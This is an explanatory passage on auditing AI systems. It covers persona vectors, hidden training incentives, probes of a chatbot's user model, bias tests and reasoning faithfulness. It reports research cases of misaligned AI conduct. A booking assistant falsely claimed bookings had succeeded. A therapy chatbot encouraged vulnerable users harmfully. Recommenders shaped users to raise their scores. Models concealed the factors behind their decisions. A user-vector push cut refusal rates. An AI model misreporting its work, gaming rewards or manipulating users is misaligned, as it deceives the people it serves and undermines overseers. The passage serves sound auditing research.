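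Subtraction also cancels whatever the two versions share, so if the earlier model already flattered people, the difference may not reveal the flattery. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, and can still steer the finished model. Developers should therefore keep early versions for auditors to compare. If none exists, an auditor might compare the system with a different model, as *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does, though that paper presents its method as a first step whose findings need rigorous confirmation.

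### Persona vectors

A persona vector uses subtraction to look for a trait chosen in advance. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, researchers prompt a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, and contrast the activations. For flattery, the average difference would give a direction v. The score

s = h · v / |v|

then measures how far the activations h for any piece of text lie along that direction. An auditor could score a whole training set and read the highest-scoring examples first. To track drift, the auditor could score the model's answers to the same prompts after each stage of training.

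There is good evidence that these directions affect behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of persona directions throughout narrow training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding the same directions to a model without that training raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4%. Editing the weights afterwards did not remove the disposition, so it is better to catch the drift during training. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) takes a similar approach to teacher and student models, measuring how far the student has drifted towards the teacher's trait and using that measurement to control the training.

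Some of the risk may be detectable before training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) were able to use activations recorded before narrow training to predict detailed alignment scores after it.

Successfully steering a model with a vector doesn't show how accurately the vector sorts documents. False positives can outnumber the examples sought when those are rare, as in a search for rare hidden objectives. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 of a million examples flatter, and that a vector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. A developer could delete everything flagged and lose only about 2% of the data, but an auditor reading the flagged examples would find that only one in 23 was flattering. Developers need to measure both error rates on their own data, using examples labelled by people, because natural flattery may look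 different from the kind a model produces on request.

The standard procedure also fails to extract some traits. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports one such case, in which researchers recovered the direction by borrowing a vector from a related fine-tuned model. The paper leaves open whether such vectors still work after further fine-tuning. Anyone using one to track drift should extract it again from each new version, because a change in what the vector represents could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the model.

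### Training methods that reward changing the user

Examining data and weights can reveal what a system has already learned, and testing the training method can give warning of what it might learn next. For example, a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by learning what readers like, or by changing readers until they are easier to predict.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two unit tests (very simple checks of one property) for whether a training method finds the second route. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if the incentive did not exist, and revealed when enough training would lead the learner to pursue it.

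In the first test, a learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers with an average of zero, and its penalty is the squared error. The best guess is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round. A learner fails the test if it accepts a larger error now in exchange for an easier problem later.

In the second test, a learner plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

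| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | ½ | 0 |

Defecting earns the learner an extra half point now but loses it a full point in the next round. The researchers set the learner to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. Cooperating is a failure here because the learner is giving up reward now to change the future, as a recommender does when it changes its readers.

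Ordinary training almost always passed the test, but population-based training, which runs many learners side by side, often failed. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20% and makes random changes to their settings. No single learner looks ahead, but one that happens to cooperate starts the next round in a better position, scores well when compared with the others, and gets copied. The selection step therefore favours a long-term strategy even though each learner's own rewards do not. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common.

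Failures occurred even when the comparison came after every round, which left no time for an investment to pay off. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection relied on a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated last time and so tends to have a higher current score. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, can rely on the same correlation without a population. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time.

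Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next, so cooperating gives it no advantage over its rivals. This brought cooperation close to its level under ordinary training in most of the unit tests, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners compared every round.

Swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and groups of readers visited more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Population-based training improved predictions but also changed readers' interests faster and further. Swapping may have failed because these changes accumulated over hundreds of rounds. Each learner would keep moving to readers whom the others had already changed, so swapping would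 not cleanly separate an action from its later benefits. Recommendations in the simulation also changed readers regardless of the learners' incentives, which no rearrangement of learners could prevent.

Population-based training changed readers more than ordinary training did only when the recommenders were more than 60% accurate. Below that, it changed them less. A developer who tested a weak prototype could therefore get a reassuring result that would not hold for the finished product.

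Companies now train recommenders directly on people's reactions. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a deployed video recommender whose watch time rose by 0.610% with reinforcement learning on user feedback, and by 0.537% when a learned reward model supplied the scores. It argues that user feedback reflects real preferences and so reduces the risk of reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended job). Work by Krueger and colleagues gives reason to doubt this. Watch time can rise because the system has become better at finding videos people like or because it has changed what they like, and we can't tell which from watch time alone.

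### Learning from people's approval

Chatbots can also learn unintended ways to win approval. Williams and colleagues trained a therapy chatbot that learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful encouragement. They also trained a booking assistant whose booking tool returned an error. Simulated users gave the assistant poor ratings when it reported the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

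The researchers tried to prevent this by having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying but began to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather suited a trip to New York. The researchers also mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total. In the therapy setting this barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on public safety tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the fix had worked. Reading the therapy chatbot's reasoning helped little, because the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

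When other language models judged the conversations, they could recognise the blatant cases but often missed the subtle ones. This kind of review also needs conversations like those in the training data, which outsiders rarely have.

The therapy chatbot could tell from people's messages whom to target. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a model mostly cannot tell who wants flattery. They trained a small model on conversations with simulated users and used the users' emotional reactions as the reward. The share of users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong ranged from none to half. The researchers then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in half of them.

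Before training, the model took the side of 34% of the people at fault. That figure rose by three to four points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seeking users. Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Endorsement rose by 11 points among people at fault who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points among those who didn't ask. After training, the model distinguished people at fault from others at least as well as before, but it was more willing to endorse everyone.

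When Zhang and colleagues told the model during training what each user wanted, it did flatter selectively. It endorsed people seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became harder on most other people. An auditor testing a tutor like Ana's could log in as a nervous pupil and then as a calm one, but this can expose flattery only if the tutor treats the two differently. If it can't tell them apart, it may praise both too much, so the auditor should also check how it marks wrong answers against how an earlier version marked them.

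Standard sycophancy and empathy tests missed the change, much as they had with the therapy chatbot. One test counted warm replies as validating even when those replies also told the person they were at fault. The researchers found the change because they used posts with a known verdict and looked separately at the writers who were at fault.

The researchers also examined models that other groups had released after similar empathy training. Compared with their base models, five of the six usable ones more often endorsed people who were at fault and had asked for honesty. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment because the released models differ from their base models in several ways. Also, a prediction the researchers had registered for two of the models held for only one.

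The controlled experiments used simulated users, but developers have begun to train chatbots on real ones. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes an earlier system with a reward model that predicted users' positive reactions in live traffic. The system increased use but also created pressure towards reward hacking, which its developers had to balance against helpfulness and safety.

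An auditor can examine a reward model of this kind before anyone trains a chatbot on it. For each of many mistaken messages, the auditor writes one reply that agrees and one that corrects the mistake, then compares their scores. Even a slightly higher average score for agreement deserves attention. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how stronger optimisation moves a model further towards high-scoring replies. Generating many replies and keeping the one with the best score has the same effect.

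## Reading a system's model of its user

Examining how a tutoring assistant was trained can reveal that it learned to flatter anxious pupils, but not whether it currently judges a particular pupil to be anxious. That judgment forms in the assistant's activations while the pupil types, and an auditor can't read it directly as they could a profile in a memory file.

Flattery is only one reason to examine a system's model of its user. *Language Models Model Us* points out that people may not want a chatbot to work out their gender, ethnicity or beliefs at all. It adds that a system needs a good model of its listener to keep up a sophisticated deception, because it has to avoid saying things the listener won't believe.

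Asking an assistant what it has inferred about its user may not help. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) warn that language models often give convincing but false accounts of how they reached an answer. The team therefore read the model's activations instead. Researchers have since trained some models to conceal a user's gender, which is another reason not to rely on asking. Later work on user models mostly builds on the 2024 experiment or disputes it.

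### Four probes

Chen and colleagues found no suitable public collection of conversations labelled with facts about the user, so they had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write one. In a typical prompt, they asked for a chat between an assistant and a male user, and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected his gender. This gave them 13,900 conversations labelled by age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, averaging 7.5 turns each.

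The researchers checked the labels by having GPT-4 guess each attribute from the text. Its guesses matched the labels 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, so the text usually revealed the attribute. GPT-4 couldn't judge education unless the user had stated it. The researchers also dropped a non-binary category, partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

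Next they ran the conversations through LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta. After the user's last message they added the beginning of a sentence, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the 5,120 activations at its final token. They fitted a logistic probe to these numbers:

p = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The x values are the activations and the θ values are the coefficients the probe learns. The function σ turns any total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the user belongs to a category. A total of 0 gives 0.5, and a total of 2 gives 0.88. Each category had its own probe. One probe, for example, separated adolescents from users of all other ages.

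The researchers fitted the probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. At the best layer, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status. Choosing the best layer on the same test conversations inflates these figures, but probably not by much. Accuracy generally rose in deeper layers, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign that the probes weren't simply picking up the words of the conversation.

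### Changing the estimate

To test whether the model acts on what the probes read, Chen and colleagues changed the activations and watched the answers. They trained a second set, called control probes, on the activations at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. The model is about to answer at that point, so the activations should contain whatever it will use. The intervention was

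x′ = x + Nv

where v is the direction given by the control probe's coefficients and N is the strength of the push, which they set at 8. They applied it in layers 20 to 29 and repeated it for every token until the answer was complete.

For each attribute, the researchers wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The model answered each question twice, once with a push towards one kind of user and once with a push towards a contrasting kind. GPT-4 then had to tell which answer was which, a task where guessing would succeed about half the time.

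| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading probes, accuracy | 98% | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| Control probes, accuracy | 96% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Reading probes, successful interventions | 90% | 80% | 87% | 93% |
| Control probes, successful interventions | 100% | 93% | 100% | 97% |

The control probes were slightly worse at reading every attribute but better at changing the model's answers. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that the direction with the highest reading accuracy is the one the model uses.

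One of the changed answers was about how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers pushed its estimate of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. This was false, whereas suggesting a cheaper flight might have helped someone on a budget. In a single transcript, the false claim would look like an ordinary mistake. An auditor would have to compare the two answers to see that it depended on the chatbot's estimate of the user.

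The example doesn't show how often this chatbot gives poorer people false answers, because a push of strength 8 may be larger than anything an ordinary conversation produces. To find the rate, an auditor could ask the same question after natural conversations with richer and poorer users.

### Showing people what the chatbot assumes

Chen and colleagues built the probes into a dashboard called TalkTuner. It sits beside the chat and shows the most likely category for each of the four attributes, with the probe's confidence as a percentage. Every attribute starts as "unknown". If the display shows "female", the user can pin the setting to "male", and the chatbot rewrites its answer with the matching intervention.

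Nineteen people tried it, asking for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used a plain chatbot for one task, the display for another, and the display with controls for the third. After six turns, the display matched their self-reported age, gender and education 78% of the time on average.

This result is weaker than it looks, because all 19 participants had a degree, 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A display that labelled everyone a college-educated woman aged 18 to 64 would have been right at least 82% of the time. Accuracy over whole conversations was also higher for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%), but with eight men and 11 women, this is only weak evidence of a real difference. The researchers didn't ask participants about their socioeconomic status, so they couldn't check the probe for it on real people.

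The study is better evidence of what people can find with such a tool. Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers, including some that the researchers hadn't expected. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his status towards "low", and got an eight-day trip. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Participants knew which setting they had changed, so expectation may explain some of what they noticed, but an auditor could check each report with a controlled comparison.

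The dashboard was also useful when it was wrong about the user. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. Chen and colleagues saw several cases like this, in which a reading was false about the user but matched the chatbot's behaviour. For an audit of Ana's tutor, whether the readings match the tutor's behaviour matters more than whether the tutor is right about her.

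Five participants found it uncomfortable to see the chatbot's assumptions, and seven worried about privacy. Participants still rated their desire to see the user model at 6.11 out of 7 on average. Most were students or researchers with a background in science or technology, and the general public might react differently.

### Asking questions of the activations

Someone has to choose a probe's categories in advance. TalkTuner could not report that a user seemed lonely or easy to frighten, because nobody had trained a probe for that. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed a more flexible task, LatentQA, in which a system answers questions about a model's activations in plain English. They fine-tuned a second language model, the decoder, on activations paired with questions and correct answers, much as developers train models to answer questions about pictures. The decoder could uncover the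 system prompt that governed a model's behaviour. Researchers can also use the decoder's error score as a training signal to change the original model, for instance to reduce bias.

It is hard to know the correct answers for a decoder that reads a system's model of its user, because the decoder should report what the system assumes about the user, even if that is false. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation Transluce published datasets and decoders for this problem in *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*. They were concerned that an assistant might, for example, infer that someone is paranoid and then reinforce the person's unfounded fears.

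Choi and colleagues labelled each dialogue by having the model answer several questions in response to it, and kept the dialogue only if all the answers fitted the same assumption about the user. The labels are therefore based on the model's behaviour, but they are still noisy. Choi and colleagues report that their decoder did better than asking the model directly and also worked in new contexts. The decoder also predicted how the model would behave after targeted changes to the model's internal computation, which is good evidence that the decoder had picked up something the model uses.

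A decoder that writes fluent English can give a plausible answer that has little to do with the activations. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, made the answers easier to check by restricting what the decoder receives. Their encoder compares the activations at each token with 32,768 learned directions, called concepts, and keeps only the 16 strongest matches. The decoder receives those concepts and the question, but never the original activations. The encoder doesn't see the question, so it can't select concepts to suit a particular answer.

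They trained the encoder and decoder on web text cut into short passages. The model under study, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, read the first two thirds of a passage. The encoder compressed the model's activations from the middle third into concepts, and the decoder used those concepts to predict the last third. This training needs no labels, so it can use a great deal of text. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* predicts that assistants trained this way on large amounts of data will probably become better than people at the narrow task of understanding a given AI model.

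The researchers then fine-tuned the decoder on questions about 78 user attributes and tested it on two it had not seen, gender and age. When it had been trained on little web text, it did much worse than a LatentQA decoder. With 36 million tokens or more, the two were about equal, although the LatentQA decoder had access to all the activations. For user models, the decoder therefore provided a list of concepts that an auditor can inspect, with little loss of accuracy.

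The concepts can be crude, though. For one male user, the descriptions of the relevant concepts mentioned the names "Jeff" and "Luis". An auditor could see the connection with men but would learn little about the model's assumptions.

Huang and colleagues also tested a case where the model misreported its own reasoning. They asked it for a large prime, such as the 9,950th, and gave it a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer. When they asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever method. The decoders revealed the hint much more often than the model did, but they worked best after the researchers removed the narrow channel. A developer may therefore have to choose between a decoder whose answers are easy to check and one that finds more.

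### Following the inference to the answer

Probes and decoders read activations at one point in the network. Circuit tracing tries to follow the computation from input to output through individual neurons, the small units whose activations the network combines. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give each neuron a score:

score = activation × gradient of the output with respect to that activation

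The gradient measures how much the output would change if the neuron's activation changed slightly. Networks aren't linear, so the researchers hold some parts of the calculation fixed while they compute the gradient. They then test the highest-scoring neurons by setting all the others to their average values and running the original network. On a grammar task, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb.

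The researchers had the model name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found a group of neurons for Texas. When they suppressed these neurons, the model named the capitals of other states. They then applied the same method to user modelling, which earlier circuit-tracing work had not studied.

To find neurons that track an attribute such as gender, an auditor would measure how well each neuron's score separates one group from the rest in a set of labelled conversations. This is the probability that a randomly chosen conversation from the group gives the neuron a higher score than a randomly chosen conversation from the rest. A result of 0.5 means the neuron is uninformative, and a result near 0 or 1 means it tracks the attribute closely.

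A probe depends only on how active the neurons are, whereas this score also depends on how much they affect the output. A neuron that responds to Ana's anxiety but doesn't affect the reply would get a low score, so the method comes closer than a probe to finding information the tutor uses.

The results are still difficult to read because even a fairly complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and the automatic descriptions of neurons can be misleading. In an addition task, one neuron contributed almost exclusively when the sum ended in 1, but its description was about the word "and" in lists. An auditor who searched the descriptions for "gender" could miss a neuron that changes answers according to the user's gender.

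### Learning a user vector that can be read and changed

Chen and colleagues needed different probes for reading and for changing the user model. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) train one compact representation for both. They define a "belief" as the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers to a question about the user, without implying that the model is conscious.

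The researchers collected about 27,000 real chats and 31,000 adversarial prompts, and chose 13 user attributes, including income, emotional state and whether the user's intent is benign or adversarial. For each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about the user, varying the order of the options and averaging the results to cancel any preference for a particular letter. This gave a set of probabilities b for each attribute.

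They then took two copies of the model and froze their weights. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix A compresses its activations h into a user vector of 128 numbers:

v = Ah

The second copy sees only a question about the user. A matrix B adds the vector to its activations:

h′ = h + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second copy's answers b̂ match the probabilities b. It reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ b log(b / b̂), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. The second copy never receives the conversation, so all its information about the user has to come through the 128 numbers.

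Holmov and colleagues tested the vector by pushing it towards a different kind of user and repeating the questions. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the answers about the targeted attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for pushing the original activations in the ordinary way and 13% for random pushes. In two other small models, the advantage over ordinary pushing was 23 and 13 percentage points.

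The vector doesn't fully separate one attribute from another. When the researchers shifted one attribute in Llama, answers about the other 12 changed 37% of the time on average. An auditor who changed a tutor's estimate of Ana's age might also change its estimate of her mood, and then misidentify which one changed the tutor's reply.

Evaluators may also mistake a default for an inference. When the researchers decoded the average user vector, it described a male, European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral user with benign intent. The models were confident only about the benign intent, and the average probably reflects the chats used to compute it. Still, a reading of "male" early in a conversation may not be based on anything the person has written.

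### How much the words give away

The same objection applies to all these reading methods, and *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) states it most precisely. We can't interpret a probe's score until we know how well someone could have predicted the attribute without looking inside the model.

Garg compares every score with two reference points. The floor is the best score possible from some simple description of the input, such as word counts. The ceiling is the best score possible from the whole input. If T is the quantity to predict, O the simple description and I the whole input, then

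floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Var(T) is how much T varies, and E[Var(T | O)] is how much of that variation remains, on average, once we know O. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead. The distance between the two points is the headroom, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If a probe scores 0.6 with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, U is 0.1 / 0.4, or 0.25, and the probe has found little beyond the simple description. With a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7, the same score gives a U of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83.

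To calculate the floor for Chen and colleagues' probes, Garg trained a simple classifier on their published conversations. It counted words, pairs of words and short runs of letters, and gave more weight to the rarer ones. It did not use LLaMa2Chat or any other language model.

| | Age | Gender | Education | Socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word and letter counts (floor) | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
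| Chen and colleagues' reading probes | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Counts learned from GPT-3.5 chats, tested on LLaMa2Chat chats | 0.88 | 0.76 | no data | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scored within the margin of error of the baseline, and the control probes scored slightly below it. The classifier did about as well when it saw only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues were in what the invented users wrote. This was to be expected, because the prompts had asked for conversations that reflected the attribute. These results also undermine the argument from deeper layers, because the best layer did no better than counting words.

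The bottom row of the table suggests that some of the clues were quirks of the model that wrote the conversations. A classifier trained on GPT-3.5's portrayal of women was much less accurate on LLaMa2Chat's. Chen and colleagues mixed conversations from both models in training and testing, so their scores don't show how well the probes would work if trained on one model's conversations and tested on the other's. That experiment would be easy to run. If the probes stayed near 0.94 for gender while the word-count classifier fell to 0.76, that would be decent evidence that the probes detect something beyond vocabulary.

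U is nearly useless here because the floor is so close to the ceiling. Garg sets the ceiling at 1 because the true ceiling is unknown. For gender, the rounded figures give U = (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. But the margin of error on the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so U could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. Garg therefore compares the raw scores.

None of this shows that LLaMa2Chat lacks a user model. The chatbot may well estimate the user's gender from the same words that the classifier counts. But Chen and colleagues' conversations reveal the user's attributes so plainly that the test would give the same score whether the chatbot estimates those attributes or only records the words that reveal them. Garg concludes that the published accuracies can neither establish a user model nor rule one out.

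Other probes pass the same test. Researchers trained probes to detect whether a statement is true, using statements that compare numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a classifier based on wording scored 0.49, about chance, because the vocabulary it learned from the number statements didn't help with the translations.

User models need tests of this kind, in which the person's wording doesn't reveal the answer. The Transluce data partly meet this requirement. In one example, the system prompt states that the user is a woman, and she then asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder reads only the activations from her question, which contains no clue to her gender. If it outputs "female", the activations must have carried that fact over from the system prompt. That is evidence that the model stored a fact about the user, but the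 fact was in the prompt, so the model didn't have to infer it. The floor would be high again if it were measured on the whole input, because a simple search of the system prompt would find the word "woman".

Holmov and colleagues also found that probes trained on prompts with an artificial, explicit cue about the user can do much worse on natural conversations. They scored the probes with F1, which penalises both misses and false positives and has a maximum of 1. In Llama, the probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on them. Some of the drop may come from a change in what the probes had to predict, since the labels for natural conversations were the model's own answers. But an auditor who trained a probe for anxiety on pupils who say "I'm so nervous" should expect it to miss many anxious pupils who don't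 say so.

Belief Self-Distillation still lacks an adequate lower baseline. It used probes trained on random vectors, which contain no information about the user. A classifier that counted the words in the conversations would have been a stronger baseline, and it might have predicted many of the model's answers.

Garg's reference points can also prevent a false alarm. In a controlled experiment with small networks, a probe's score dropped from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling also dropped, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom as before. On its own, the lower score made it look as if the networks had stopped representing the quantity properly. A probe for anxiety might likewise do badly at a new school because the pupils there write messages that reveal less.

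### What the interventions add

A word counter is outside the chatbot, so changing its estimate wouldn't affect the chatbot's answers. Chen and colleagues changed activations inside the network, and the answers changed in the expected direction for at least 28 of the 30 questions on every attribute. Garg's floor doesn't weaken this result, which is the best reason to think that the control probes found something the chatbot uses.

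It is less clear what the researchers found. A direction that makes advice more feminine might represent an estimate that the user is a woman, or a bundle of topics such as dresses and hairstyles. Even the Hawaii answer could come from a general push towards cheap travel. The researchers chose questions that were likely to be sensitive to the attribute, and they assumed that the model represents each attribute independently. The leakage in Belief Self-Distillation makes that assumption doubtful.

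Holmov and colleagues ran a more demanding test by trying to change whether Llama-3.1-8B refuses harmful requests. They left each request unchanged and pushed only the user vector, from adversarial intent towards benign. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random pushes of the same size, and a push from female to male, had much weaker effects, so the drop wasn't just the result of disturbing the network. Without any push, a request's position along the same direction predicted with 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse it, across 390 prompts.

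This is the strongest evidence so far that a model's estimate of its user affects a decision that matters for safety. It also reveals a weakness, since someone could use the same push to get harmful answers. They would need white-box access to the activations and a trained pair of matrices, but anyone with that much access could already remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

But "intent" may be too specific a name for what the researchers changed. The directions for benign intent, trust in AI, tolerance of AI errors and a friendly manner were almost the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. Much of the training data also came from adversarial prompts, in which hostile users and harmful requests tend to occur together. The push may therefore have made the request seem less dangerous, as well as or instead of making the user seem better intentioned, and the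 comparison with gender doesn't rule this out.

An auditor could test the explanation based on a user model by applying the push and then asking the model about the request and the user separately. The explanation would be much more convincing if the model still rated the request as dangerous but now rated the user as harmless. Another test would put the same request after natural conversations with different people, without the push, and check whether refusals follow the model's estimate of each person's intent.

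## Finding out what information a system stores and uses

Changing a model's activations requires white-box access, and it can be hard to say exactly what the change did. An auditor with only black-box access can change the input instead. In a paired-input test, the auditor gives the system two versions of a case that differ in one fact and compares the decisions. If the decisions flip more often in one direction than in the other, the system is using that fact or something that changed along with it.

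### Counting the decisions that flip

Suppose a bank has a language model approve or reject loan applications, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats married applicants differently from single ones. The auditor writes 1,000 applications in two versions that differ only in marital status. In this invented example, the model makes the same decision on both versions of 860 applications. It approves only the married version of 90 and only the single version of 50. Being married therefore raises the approval rate by

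(90 − 50) / 1,000 = 4 percentage points.

To judge whether chance could explain this, the auditor looks only at the 140 flips. If marital status made no difference, each flip would be as likely to favour one version as the other, like a coin toss. The gap between the two counts would then have a standard error of √(90 + 50), or about 11.8. The actual gap is 40, which is

40 / 11.8 ≈ 3.4 standard errors.

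Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about seven times in 10,000. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the auditor had used 1,000 married applicants and 1,000 different single ones, and the model had approved about half of each group, the same 4-point difference would be only 1.8 standard errors.

Some of the 140 flips may have nothing to do with marital status, because language models usually choose their words partly at random and may reach different decisions on identical applications. The auditor should submit some identical pairs to find out how often this happens. Real effects can also cancel out. If being married helped 70 older applicants and hurt 70 younger ones, the net effect would be zero. Splitting the results by age would reveal this, but the auditor would have to think of checking age.

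Someone also has to decide which facts to vary. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 30 cases, without the decisions, and suggest facts that might matter. Their software then wrote versions of each case with and without each fact. About five in every 100 irrelevant facts would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance, so the researchers divided the 5% by the number of facts they tested. The marital-status result would be significant if the auditor had tested 50 facts (a threshold of 0.1%) but not 100 (0.05%).

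The method was tested on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It found gender and race effects that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as effects of Spanish fluency, English proficiency and formal writing that the earlier work had not covered. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so an auditor should repeat those tests before relying on the results.

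### Proxies, and what a null result covers

Suppose the auditor next raises the income stated on each application and finds no effect. The model may still be using income, because both versions of each application had the same postcode and the model could be estimating income from that. The postcode would then be a proxy, a fact that stands in for another one, and deleting income from the application form wouldn't stop the model from taking income into account.

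If the postcode is kept fixed, the test measures the effect of the stated income alone. The auditor could change the postcode too, but it also carries information about house prices and ethnicity, so it would be harder to tell which of these the model had used. The auditor should report which version they ran.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether models treat a candidate's college as a proxy for race. They took anonymised résumés and added membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black college such as Howard or at a mostly white one such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates from the Black colleges. The researchers acknowledge that a college can also signal prestige or region. Using separate data, they had found directions for race and gender in the models' activations. Neutralising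 those directions removed most of the gap, which is their best evidence that race was involved.

Their main experiment shows that a null result in a simple test may not hold in a more realistic one. Earlier researchers had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed race and gender gaps in simple hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks reproduced this, then added realistic details such as the company's name, location and culture. With the same instructions against bias, the racial gap in one model's interview rate rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. The gaps consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, and they persisted when the researchers deleted the diversity language from one company's description.

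Small changes to the task also affected the results. Three commercial models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the researchers asked for reasoning before the answer, but it returned when they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An evaluator who stopped after the second test could have wrongly concluded that the models were fair.

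A null result covers only the facts the auditor varied, in the settings the auditor tried. It also has a margin of error. If the decision flips in 140 of 1,000 pairs, the margin is about 2.3 percentage points either way, so a measured net effect of zero is compatible with a true effect of 2 points. For a bank that decides a million applications, a 2-point effect would amount to 20,000 decisions.

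A tutoring assistant has many proxies for a student's nervousness. If an auditor deletes "I'm so nervous" from Ana's message, the assistant still has access to the answer she left unfinished and the two times she asked whether she was stupid.

### Whether the stated reasoning reveals what a system used

Reading a model's reasoning takes much less work than running thousands of pairs of résumés, but it can miss bias that the pairs reveal. Karvonen and Marks found 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, yet its reasoning never gave either as a factor.

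Arcuschin and colleagues found something similar in loan decisions by the same model. Across 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses where the decision flipped. In one pair of applications with the same debt-to-income ratio, it called the ratio an insurmountable concern in one and said that good credit outweighed it in the other. An auditor who read only one of these explanations would find it sensible.

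Researchers have measured these omissions more systematically with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 open-weight models. Their acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on model family and training than on size. Young also cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

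The rate of acknowledgment an auditor finds depends on which text the auditor can see. A keyword search found acknowledgments in the models' reasoning in about 87.5% of cases, but in the answers they gave afterwards in only 28.6%. The rate also depends on the scoring method. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so a small gap between two models' rates may not reflect a real difference between them.

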